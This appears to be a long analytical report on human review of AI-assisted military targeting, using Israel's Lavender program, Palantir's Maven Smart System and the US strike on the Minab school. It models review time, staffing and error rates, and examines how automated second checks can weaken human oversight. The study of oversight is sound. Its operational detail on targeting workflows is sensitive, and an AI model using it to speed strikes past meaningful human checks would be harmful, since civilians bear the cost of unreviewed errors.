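The Jerusalem Post describes an internal audit of a language program that searched intercepted conversations. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the program could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit. An analyst who knows Arabic and the speakers might be able to tell the difference, but would have to listen to the call and perhaps several others. If the military had allowed only 20 seconds, the analyst could have done little more than accept the program's output.

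None of this reporting establishes how many strikes followed the short check. Human Rights Watch reported in *Gaza* that it was impossible to document when and where the military was using the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

### What the figures add up to

If officers had spent 20 seconds on each of 37,000 people, reviewing the whole list would have taken about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one person. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. Both figures are calculated from assumed rates and don't measure what happened in Gaza.

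The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of his own practice at one stage, and others may have been faster or slower. The 37,000 figure is the peak of a fluctuating count of people marked, and nobody outside the military knows how many of them were attacked. By mid-December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets of every kind, according to OPB, so by then it could not have bombed 37,000 people one at a time. Before a strike, reviewers may also have removed some names that were wrongly included, as Mimran and Dahan would expect.

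The error rate is also unclear because Abraham gives two versions of what the sample measured. In one, 90 percent of those selected had an affiliation with Hamas; in the other, the remaining 10 percent did not belong to its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer could count as a correct result by the first definition and a mistake by the second. One source who had worked with Lavender's developers said they had included civil defence workers among their examples of Hamas operatives. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, the law of war could have protected well over 10 percent of the people listed. The figure of 3,700 is also not a count of the people who died by mistake, since a bomb on a house usually kills others too.

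A shortage of time doesn't fully explain why B.'s checks were so brief. He said he did "dozens" a day. Even 90 checks of 20 seconds each would have taken only half an hour, and he could have spent five minutes on each in a working day of seven and a half hours. He presumably had other duties, and he said that the short check saved a lot of time. But the protocol, as he described it, required him to establish only whether the target was a man, which takes about 20 seconds.

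### Whether a quick judgement can be enough

Experienced people recognise some things almost at once. An imagery analyst who has studied rocket launchers for ten years may identify one in a second, while a novice may get it wrong even after an hour. If the criterion required long deliberation about every entry, it would reject some of the best judgements in the process.

However, fast recognition works only when the object has features that the expert can perceive and that reliably distinguish it from other things, and when the expert has found out many times whether earlier judgements were right. A launcher in a clear photograph and a male voice meet the first condition, but membership of an armed group does not. The second condition requires feedback, and the New York Times found that the Israeli military routinely failed to review civilian harm after its strikes. An officer who never learns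 that a target was actually a militant's brother cannot learn to avoid that mistake.

Under the old Israeli procedure, an officer who had months of investigation on file might also have needed only 20 seconds to confirm that a brigade commander was still a target. B. said the junior suspects were different because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war and did not know who they were. The military could reply that the tools use only intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised. That gives some protection against bad data, but confirming that a phone call took place does not establish that the caller is a fighter.

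A short review is acceptable if the reviewer can see the answer at a glance, or if someone else has already worked it out and nothing has changed since. Neither condition was met for the junior suspects, as Abraham's sources described them.

One of those sources defended the short check on different grounds. He argued that war leaves no time to investigate every target, so an officer should save the effort for senior commanders and accept some mistakes about the rest. Rationing time this way is sensible if the aim is to avoid missing important enemies, but makes much less sense as a way of protecting civilians. If a program misidentifies a father and his family is bombed, the harm to them is the same whether he was listed as a junior fighter or a general. The military also gains less from killing a junior fighter, which makes the risk harder to justify.

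### Whether more time would have helped

B. doubted that more human involvement would have improved the decisions. He said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief or anger can impair a reviewer's judgment, but reviewers at this stage could only pass or reject names that Lavender had already marked. A careful reviewer would have shortened the list, and a vengeful one who passed every name would have left it unchanged. Human review could have made matters worse only indirectly, for instance if commanders had trusted the list more because people had checked it, or had lowered the threshold to replace the names that reviewers removed.

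It is less certain that extra minutes would have caught the common errors. Suppose a militant gives his phone to his brother, and Lavender marks the brother. A reviewer with an hour instead of 20 seconds could read through the phone's movements, contacts and past calls. Most of this would still point to a militant, because a militant had the phone for most of that time, and the reviewer might become more confident in the wrong answer. If the military had a recording of the militant's voice, comparing it with a recent call might expose the mistake in a minute or two. B. was already listening to the voice, but only to check whether it was a man's.

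More time also does little to help a reviewer whose superiors don't want rejections. B. recalled that superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets. Longer reviews under the same pressure might have produced fuller files but much the same list. Klonowska has argued more generally that fast, high-volume recommendations create a climate in which people feel they should not ignore them.

### Whether a fixed minimum would work

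A rule that nobody may approve an entry in less than, say, five minutes would have advantages. An officer under pressure could cite it, an inspector could check compliance from the system's logs, and no commander could argue that 20 seconds was appropriate in the circumstances. It also wouldn't take much time. Five minutes for each of 37,000 names comes to about 3,100 hours, which 100 people could complete in four days. An hour for each name would take the same 100 people more than six weeks.

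A five-minute minimum would demand little of a force, which suggests that it would also change little by itself. Reviewers could open a file, do something else and approve the target when the time was up. Commanders might come to treat the minimum as the normal time, even for an apartment block whose upper floors house displaced families. A minimum long enough for that building would be too long for a lorry about to launch a rocket at a town. A force could exempt urgent targets, but it would then have a reason to call more targets urgent.

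It makes more sense to prescribe what the reviewer must do than how long the review must take. If a program has marked a man because of his phone, the rule might require the reviewer to confirm who is using the phone now, find evidence of what the man does from a source unconnected with the phone, and check who else is in the house. Suppose that even a fast reviewer needs three minutes for the phone, four for the other source and two for the house, or nine minutes in total. An approval after 20 seconds would then prove that the reviewer had skipped most of the work, unless a colleague had already done it. Spending the full nine minutes would not prove that the reviewer had made the checks, only that there had been time for them.

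An average can hide how little time reviewers spent on most names. If officers approve nine names in 20 seconds each and spend an hour on a tenth, the average is more than six minutes, and a spokesman could truthfully quote that figure. A record of the time spent on each entry and what the reviewer opened is much harder to misread.

If the Israeli military released such records for late 2023, they could show whether B.'s practice was typical and whether anyone in the target room spent longer on the same names. If most files on junior suspects received 20 seconds in total, the claim that analysts examined each one independently would be untenable. If most received an hour, B.'s experience would look exceptional, but analysts might still have spent that hour rereading the records of a phone that had changed hands.

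## Number of targets and number of reviewers: the evidence from Maven

How long a reviewer can spend on an entry depends on how many entries arrive and how many people share them. Under the staffing criterion, review is possible only if a force has enough reviewers for the number of targets it wants to attack. The arithmetic fits on one line:

entries × minutes per entry = reviewers × minutes available to each reviewer.

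Thirty reviewers with ten hours each have an average of 30 minutes for each of 600 entries. If new software raises the number of entries to 1,200 and the force adds no staff, the average falls to 15 minutes.

The equation gives an upper limit, since reviewers also attend briefings and take breaks. It also has to hold for each role separately. If a force has a hundred analysts but only two lawyers, and the lawyers must divide all 1,000 of the day's entries between them in a twelve-hour shift, each entry gets less than a minute and a half of a lawyer's time.

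The Maven Smart System, US targeting software built by the data company Palantir, is the hardest case for this criterion because its supporters present the small number of people it needs as its main achievement.

### From a detection to a strike order on one screen

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a system that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, was using 179 data sources in 2024. Programs trained to recognise objects search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user can then select a target and compare the distance, fuel and time to strike of the aircraft or other units that could attack it. The user picks one, orders the strike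 and watches the result on the same display. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to do this in eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand.

Although Maven puts everything on one screen, *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a workflow that passes each strike request up the chain of command for approval. But people do have less to do than before. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, says the system's developers counted six points at which a human was involved in a decision. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor, but people still made the final decision to strike. Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024.

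Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude onto classified networks. According to CSIS, the models let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and can search thousands of detections for patterns over time. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can now generate lists of targets such as radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can read the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude does not itself recommend targets and mostly makes Maven's other programs easier to operate. Either way, if lists are easier to produce, reviewers will probably have more entries to check.

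The Pentagon has since changed AI suppliers. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

The interface makes it easy to agree quickly. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) reports that one officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." That pace may leave enough time to recognise tanks, but not to judge what goes on inside a building.

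### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is Probasco's report that a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the team of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The claim comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, narrowing them down to lawful ones, ranking them and assigning them to units. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets.

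If both teams handled the same number of targets in the same time, the equation implies that the later team spent a hundredth as many working minutes on each. Some of this difference may come from how the teams were counted. The figure for 2003 may include many people who supported the cell from elsewhere, while the figure of 20 leaves out the engineers from at least 21 companies who helped build the software. The corps's commander judged progress by how efficient the targeting was, and Probasco gives no error rate for either team. Matching the larger team's speed doesn't show that the smaller team would have caught as many mistakes in a city full of civilians.

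Probasco gives one good piece of evidence that the soldiers did more than approve the software's output. They sometimes switched off an algorithm when they noticed it had become less accurate. A small team that knows its software well can exercise a kind of control that a large, poorly trained team can't, but it still has limited time to review targets.

Army leaders hope to go much further and make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, each decision being to choose or dismiss a target. This would give 20 people 72 seconds per decision if only one of them looks at each target. An officer quoted by C4ISRNET said that relaying a target in the exercises now takes less than a minute. That figure measures how fast information moves between people, which can improve greatly without anyone giving the targets less thought.

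### Counting targets in the war against Iran

Published figures about Maven mix targets generated, decisions made and targets struck. A generated target is one that software or staff have proposed, and the force may never attack it. A decision may be a rejection, and one target may require several decisions. The number struck excludes targets that reviewers rejected or the force had no time to attack.

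The largest figure for Maven is a count of targets "processed". GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. Rudaw (2026), an opinion piece that attributes its numbers to the Washington Post, adds that the rate was below 100 before AI. These figures may all come from one estimate. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which used to run part of Maven, told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and language models had made it another five times faster. Starting from 100 targets a day, that gives 1,000 and then 5,000.

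The figures for strikes are lower. Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*, reports 1,000 or more targets on the first day and, citing CSIS, a pace that had settled at 300 to 500 a day by the end of three weeks. Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days in Iran, or about 340 a day. The monitoring group Airwars says the United States declared just over 3,000 in the first six months of the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, or about 17 a day. The same number of reviewers would therefore have had a twentieth of the time for each target in Iran.

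Nobody outside the military knows how many people reviewed the Iranian targets, so the table below assumes 20 reviewers, the size of the Scarlet Dragon cell, each working twelve hours a day. The last column shows how many reviewers a force would need to spend half an hour reviewing each entry.

| Entries per day | Average time with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
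| 17 (struck, Islamic State campaign) | 14 hours | 1 |
| 340 (struck, Iran average) | 42 minutes | 15 |
| 1,000 (struck, first day in Iran) | 14 minutes | 42 |
| 5,000 (claimed processing capacity) | 3 minutes | 209 |

The average pace of the Iran campaign would have been manageable, even for a small team, if reviewers had looked only at the targets that US forces struck. Careful reviewers also spend time on entries they reject, so the number struck is the minimum they could have reviewed. If they had to go through 5,000 entries to find 340 worth attacking, their workload was the one in the bottom row of the table.

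The processing figure probably doesn't mean 5,000 new targets worth attacking every day. At that rate, Maven would have produced 13,000 in less than three days. But O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". "Processed" may therefore include detections staff discarded and old entries they updated. Dividing 5,000 by the number of staff would give a frightening figure, but it might have little to do with how staff reviewed targets.

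The number of targets struck on the first day is also a poor guide to review time, because the force had months or years to prepare that list. If twenty reviewers had spent 60 eight-hour days on 1,000 fixed sites before the war, they would have had more than nine hours for each site. The number of targets hit fell similarly after the first day of Israel's earlier campaign in Lebanon. Airwars reports that the Israeli military announced 1,600 targets hit in the first 24 hours and 280 on a day later that week. But early review protects civilians only if someone checks again for changes before the attack, an issue central to the strike on the school at Minab.

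Once a war is under way, planning further ahead doesn't solve the staffing problem. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that planners normally need 72 hours to prepare a day's air missions. That gives reviewers time to wait for a fresh photograph or an answer from another agency, but it doesn't give them more working hours per target. If 340 new entries arrive every day and the team can properly check only 200, the backlog grows by 140 a day, however early the entries come in. The force must then add reviewers, strike fewer targets or spend less time checking each one.

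### Palantir's own comparison

The most dramatic claim about staffing comes from Shyam Sankar of Palantir. In the version people often repeat, planning for 1,000 targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas one person did the equivalent work for 1,000 targets in the 2026 war in two weeks.

Six months is about 26 weeks, or 1,040 hours for someone who works 40 hours a week. Fifty to a hundred people would therefore have worked 52,000 to 104,000 hours, or 52 to 104 hours for each of 1,000 targets. One person working for two weeks has 80 hours, or just under five minutes per target.

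Sankar's original statement, on Bloomberg in March 2026, was even bolder. He said that one person had done this work for "twice as many targets", according to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). For 2,000 targets, 80 hours allows 2.4 minutes each. Even working twelve hours a day without a day off, the person would have averaged only five minutes per target.

By this calculation, the work took at least 1,300 times fewer hours per target than in 2003. Sankar then said that the software makes service members "50 times more productive than the adversary". The second claim compares them with the enemy rather than with 2003, so the two claims don't strictly conflict, but the large gap between them suggests that neither came from a careful measurement.

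The comparison may also mix different tasks. Sankar called the 2003 work "planning", which might have included gathering intelligence, choosing weapons, estimating civilian harm and scheduling aircraft. In 2026 the one person may have assembled a plan from folders that others had already filled. Defense One reports that Maven draws on existing military databases, and that an intelligence directorate builds a collection of thousands of possible targets before anyone writes a war plan. Sankar's figure for 2026 would then exclude the hours others spent filling those folders, and perhaps also the time lawyers and commanders spent on the plan afterwards.

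So the figure of 2.4 minutes does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target in Iran. Sankar's statement fits two readings. If he meant that one person prepared the files and dozens of others then examined them, the figure has no bearing on whether the review was real. If the figure covers all the work anyone did on those targets, there was almost no time for review.

### Whether the saved time was clerical

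Maven's defenders say that the software removes drudgery without affecting judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven at the start, told an interviewer that before such tools people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. CSIS likewise concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". This is plausible for much of the work, because waiting an hour for a printout from another building doesn't help an analyst judge a target.

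Cukor's percentages can be combined with Sankar's hours, although both men gave only rough estimates. Three percent of 52 to 104 hours is about one and a half to three hours of analysis per target. If software had eliminated all the gathering and left the analysis untouched, each target would still have taken that long, but Sankar's figure is 2.4 minutes. The clerical explanation therefore accounts for nearly all the hours saved since 2003, but not for the fall from an hour and a half to 2.4 minutes, if both figures describe the same work.

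A force could use the software to work much faster and still give each target as much analysis as before. At an hour and a half to three hours each, 2,000 targets would occupy 39 to 78 people for two weeks. That is roughly the size of the 2003 team, but it would have handled twice as many targets in a thirteenth of the time.

Analysis itself must get somewhat faster when all the evidence is on one map, because an analyst no longer has to remember what was in the last system and may see at once that a radar signal and a photograph don't match. Defenders can therefore argue that each target needs fewer minutes, but how few are enough would still have to be measured.

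Analysts can also learn how far to trust data by gathering it themselves. An analyst who has to request a photograph finds out when it was taken, and one who phones another agency may hear that its staff have doubts. If software fetches the same material automatically, the analyst may never learn these things. A good interface could display the date and the doubts prominently, but somebody has to ask for that feature. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian casualties. He added that such casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which simply copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

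Commanders also decide how to use the time that software saves. If ten analysts used to handle 20 targets a day and software halves the work on each, they can spend twice as long on each of the 20 as the software requires, or they can handle 40. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that forces are using these systems mainly to generate as many valuable military targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review them. Manson warns that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding, according to GZERO Media. Both describe a force that has used the saved time to handle more targets, though neither says how many minutes each review gets.

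Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Cooper has given the usual assurance that humans will always make the final decisions, but has also said that AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Both statements can be true if those seconds cover only finding and sorting data. If they also include the checking, humans make the final decision after very little review.

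### The records that would decide it

The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Pigman. Manson told Hendrix that judging whether staff vet decisions adequately would require the military to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. The military may already have much of this information. People told Manson that the system tags every piece of data so that investigators can trace it.

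An auditor would need to know the number of people who took part as well as the time per decision. To apply the staffing equation, the auditor would need to know how many entries, including rejected ones, reached the analysts, the lawyers and the commanders each day, how many of each were on duty, and how much of their shift they spent on review. The total number of reviewers could mislead. If a record showed 340 strikes and 20 reviewers, but 18 of the 20 only matched weapons to targets, the other two would have had little more than four minutes for each target.

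Recording the time spent gathering evidence separately from the time spent analysing it would test the defence that the time saved was clerical. If staff spent 50 hours collecting evidence on a building in 2003 and now spend one minute, but still study that evidence for two hours, Cukor is right about where the savings came from. If the time spent studying it has also fallen to a minute, the defenders need evidence that reviewers make no more mistakes than before. Checking the results of operations afterwards, as Lewis advises, would help to supply that evidence, provided that investigators examined strikes that seemed to go well and not only those that made the news.

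## What the reviewer can know: the strike on the school at Minab

Extra staff and time do little good if everything in an entry's folder supports the attack. Meaningful human control also requires that the reviewer have access to evidence that could show the entry is wrong. If the folder describes a building as a barracks, the reviewer needs evidence that would be different if it were a school, such as a photograph from last week or a call to somebody who knows the street. Rereading the description doesn't help, because the wording would be the same either way.

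This is a demanding requirement, because analysts build a folder to make the case for a target, and the evidence against the target may be elsewhere. But the reviewer does not have to know the truth, which nobody can guarantee in a war.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, found that the strike killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission counted at least 178 deaths in this strike and another at Lamerd the same day, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Twenty-two of those deaths were at Lamerd, which leaves 156 at the school, the same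 as the local prosecutor's final count. Iranian state media had earlier reported 182 deaths, according to Egypt Independent.

### How the school stayed on the list

The school stands on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It was separated from the base about ten years before the strike. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, and in 2022 new walls separated a neighbouring medical clinic from the base as well.

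None of these signs is conclusive on its own, since bases also get new walls and gates, and a playground might serve officers' families. But the signs all pointed the same way, and there was also evidence on the ground and online. Albergotti (2026) reports in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

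In 2019, at least one American analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official database from which the US military develops targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. The note could therefore remain in one system for seven years while the record in the other stayed the same. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources also said that some analysts had identified the changes and that the information never reached the main targeting database.

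The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps the database, had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy. When President Trump made Iran's navy a top priority of the war, American planners suddenly began drawing many targets from a part of the database that the agency had had less reason to keep up to date. US records described the Minab site as a naval facility.

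Before the war, staff reportedly had only days to recheck more than a thousand targets. By the staffing equation, ten people working five twelve-hour days would have had 36 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. In that time, a reviewer could compare an old photograph with a new one, or reread the same record several times.

According to Albergotti, people usually look over each target again in a last check 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they send the target for further review by software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. This order is a weakness, because somebody has to suspect a change before anyone asks the software to look for one. A reviewer who opens a recent image of Minab without an older one beside it sees a few buildings and some walls next to a military base, much as they would expect from the record. Albergotti's sources did not know whether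 anyone had asked for the comparison at Minab.

Commanders may also have been warned. CNN reported in July that they bypassed warnings before the strike, according to the headline of Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). One of CNN's sources called the intelligence "obviously old info", according to Common Dreams. If the warning concerned only the age of the record, commanders had a reason to check the site again but would not have learned from the warning that the building was a school. Ignoring such a warning would be a smaller failure than ignoring a report of children at the site, but still a serious one, because a new photograph was an obvious remedy.

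According to the provincial governor, cited in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), the strikes across Iran began at 9.45 that morning and the school was hit an hour later. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there at the time, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. Drone footage of the gate on an earlier school day would presumably have shown pupils arriving.

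To count as accessible, evidence that could show an entry to be wrong has to be where the reviewer will see it in the ordinary course of the work, or the procedure has to require the reviewer to look for it. A criterion that counted everything on the internet would be nearly meaningless, because no reviewer can search all of it for every entry. Anyone with an internet connection could have found the school at Minab, but the analyst's note was in the wrong tool and the search for changes was optional. On this stricter reading, the procedure failed the criterion before anyone approved the target.

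### Competing accounts of the cause

Journalists and lawyers have drawn quite different lessons about the part that AI played:

| Source and date | Based on | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, March 2026 | Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign | People missed changes in satellite images and public information, or failed to record them |
| Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026 | Legal analysis | Software sped known bad data into action |
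| Bloomberg, September 2026, partly as summarised by Chennamkulath | Officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry | Outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI |

Bloomberg's officials added that some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale data.

All three accounts start from a record that was already wrong. Albergotti also has a good argument that no program picked the school. The compound would have been a deliberate target, on a list that US staff had compiled over decades, whereas the military's AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. Nothing in Bloomberg's account contradicts this. People can make such a mistake without AI, as the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed.

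Albergotti's further claim, that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, is much weaker. US forces were already using AI in this war, and it did not prevent the strike. Software might well have detected the new walls if given the right pair of images, and a language model might have found the business listing if asked to search, but that is little help to a reviewer whose program doesn't have the data.

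Human error and software error are also harder to separate than the Semafor headline implies. An officer who skips a check because they assume Maven would have raised an alarm has made a human mistake, but would not have made it without Maven. The assumption is natural, because a system that shows information from many sources on one map looks as though somebody has already checked those sources against each other.

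Woodcock and Dorsey's point about speed holds even if the software did nothing wrong, because faster strikes leave less time to correct records that were already out of date. A force that strikes 100 targets on the first day can look for other stale records overnight, whereas a force that strikes 1,000 acts on many more of them before anyone has seen the results of the first strikes.

Each group of anonymous sources may have had a reason to shift blame. Those who cited old records may have been protecting the software and its buyers, and those who cited excessive trust in software may have been protecting the agency that failed to update its records. Bloomberg's account probably deserves more weight because it is later and its sources were closer to the inquiry. It also explains more, since an outdated record alone does not explain why the final recheck failed to catch it.

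The inquiry's report could settle much of this. Its findings reached US Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report at least until after the elections of 3 November. The Crust News article adds that the investigators blame flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had apparently still not published the report in November.

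A separate review of the intelligence should show how the record went wrong. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that CNN found in July that the military had delayed this review. Crust News, citing the same CNN report, writes that nobody had ever ordered it. Either way, months after the strike the military had done little to find out which other records had the same fault.

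### The UN mission's legal findings

The UN mission reported in September that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a common standard for such missions and is well below the proof a criminal court needs.

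According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, the mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building, and rejected the idea that the missiles were meant for the base next door and hit the school by accident. This does not mean that the forces knew it was a school. The mission considered the building clearly identifiable, described the failure to identify it as "beyond mere negligence", and held that the United States had acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness".

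Recklessness is the difficult part, because it depends on knowledge of the risk, which at Minab seems to have been spread across several people. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note knew that the site had changed but presumably not that anyone would attack it in 2026, while the officers who approved the attack may not have known about the change. A state can perhaps be answerable for what its officials knew between them, but a court trying an individual has to establish what that person knew. CNN's report of bypassed warnings therefore matters a lot for any prosecution, because a commander who saw a warning that the record was old and waived the recheck would have had both pieces of knowledge.

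The label "indiscriminate" is also open to argument. Read literally, the definition in Additional Protocol I covers any attack that is not directed at a specific military objective, and a school in ordinary use is not one. But lawyers more often apply the term to attacks that do not try to separate soldiers from civilians, such as shelling a whole town. A defence lawyer would say the crew aimed at one building that they honestly took for a naval base. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, a commentary for the legal site Lawfare, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

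*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible, according to Crust News. The United States has come close to admitting the strike without formally accepting responsibility. Trump at first blamed Iran. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a congressional committee that the attack on the school "correlated" with a US strike, and in June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". An American official told the Associated Press, in an account that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in July, that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit.

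### Why more approvals would have added little

An entry like the one for Minab normally goes to analysts, lawyers and a commander, so an official could truthfully tell the public that it had several layers of human review.

Yet each of these people may do the job properly and still approve a strike on the school. A lawyer who asks whether the force may attack a Revolutionary Guard naval facility will correctly answer that it may, and a weapons specialist will correctly work out how to destroy the building. All of them take the description of the building from the same record, so their errors are correlated, and if the record is wrong, they will all be wrong.

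Suppose a target list contains 100 wrong entries. In 80 of them, a careful reader can see the mistake in the folder, perhaps because the coordinates don't match the photograph. In the other 20, the folder is consistent, but the database record behind it is out of date. Suppose also that each reviewer catches 90 percent of the visible mistakes and none of the others, while an independent check, such as comparing a new photograph with an old one, catches 70 percent of both kinds.

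| Checks | Visible mistakes left | Mistakes from the old record left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Two reviewers | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 |
| Three reviewers | 0.08 | 20 | about 20.1 |
| One reviewer and one independent check | 2.4 | 6 | 8.4 |

A second reviewer is worth having, but a third catches less than one more wrong entry. A single reviewer with a fresh photograph does better than three without one, even though nearly a third of the mistakes don't show in the photograph.

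A commander could easily misjudge this. If tests show that one reviewer lets through 28 percent of wrong entries, it is tempting to multiply and expect three reviewers to let through 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.28, or about 2 percent. The true figure on this list is ten times higher. In general, if a share *c* of the wrong entries comes from the shared record, and each reviewer misses a share *m* of the rest, then *n* reviewers let through

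*c* + (1 − *c*)*mⁿ*.

As *n* grows, the second term soon vanishes and *c* remains. Only better records or evidence from elsewhere can reduce it.

The example generously assumes that the second reviewer reads the folder as carefully as if nobody had read it before. It also spreads the old records evenly across the list, whereas in practice they probably cluster. Intelligence on many of the targets in Iran was more than a decade old, according to the law professor Adil Haque, whom Common Dreams quotes. If an agency has neglected one kind of site, a force that suddenly attacks many sites of that kind will make the same mistake repeatedly, and it can learn little about that danger from a good record elsewhere.

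The number and rank of the reviewers therefore matter less than the evidence they use. A sergeant who phones a colleague with recent knowledge of the town may add more than a general who only reads the folder. A second reviewer is still useful for other reasons, such as resisting pressure from a superior, but the extra signature should not reassure anyone that the record is accurate.

Minab suggests that a force should link its sources. The analyst's note was useless because it was in a separate tool, and linking that tool to the database would have given every later reviewer a chance to see it. But if the link feeds everything into one verdict, such as a coloured marker on a map, reviewers become even more dependent on the system's conclusion. A better design would show where the sources disagree. With it, the reviewer at Minab would have seen the database's description on one line, the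 analyst's note that the site had changed on another, and the date of each.

### Whether software can do the second look

Central Command has reportedly changed its targeting procedure since the strike, and Maven has reportedly gained software that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target. This is one sensible response to the failure that officials described to Bloomberg, in which staff expected the system to flag stale data and it did not. Software is well suited to the job because it can consistently compare two images of every site on a list, including sites where no one suspects a change.

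How much the software helps depends on what it reads and how human reviewers respond to it. It can be an independent check if it searches new satellite images, public listings and notes in other tools as well as the database record. If it only goes back over the database record, it adds one more review of the same information. Some human reviewers will probably read less carefully once they know the software is there.

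The invented list can give a rough idea of both effects. Suppose the software catches 70 percent of the mistakes its evidence could reveal, and the single reviewer either stays as careful as before or relaxes and catches only half of the visible mistakes. Without the software, 28 wrong entries got through.

| What the software reads | Reviewer stays careful | Reviewer relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh evidence | 8.4 | 18 |
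| The same old record | 22.4 | 32 |

If the reviewer starts checking less carefully, software that uses fresh evidence still improves the list, but with software that only rereads the old record, more wrong entries get through than before the force bought it. The two programs might look identical to the reviewer, since both would show a message that the intelligence has passed a second review.

For civilians, 18 wrong entries are better than 28, whoever or whatever finds the mistakes. Someone who cares only about the number of mistaken strikes should therefore welcome the software and not worry much about whether it leaves the reviewer less to do. But the official assurance is that people make the decision, and the software can support or undermine that. If it shows the reviewer two photographs with the new wall marked, and holds the entry until the reviewer has dealt with the question, the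 reviewer knows more than before and has a real choice. If it removes doubtful entries itself and marks the rest as passed, the reviewer is approving software's assessment of a list that software produced.

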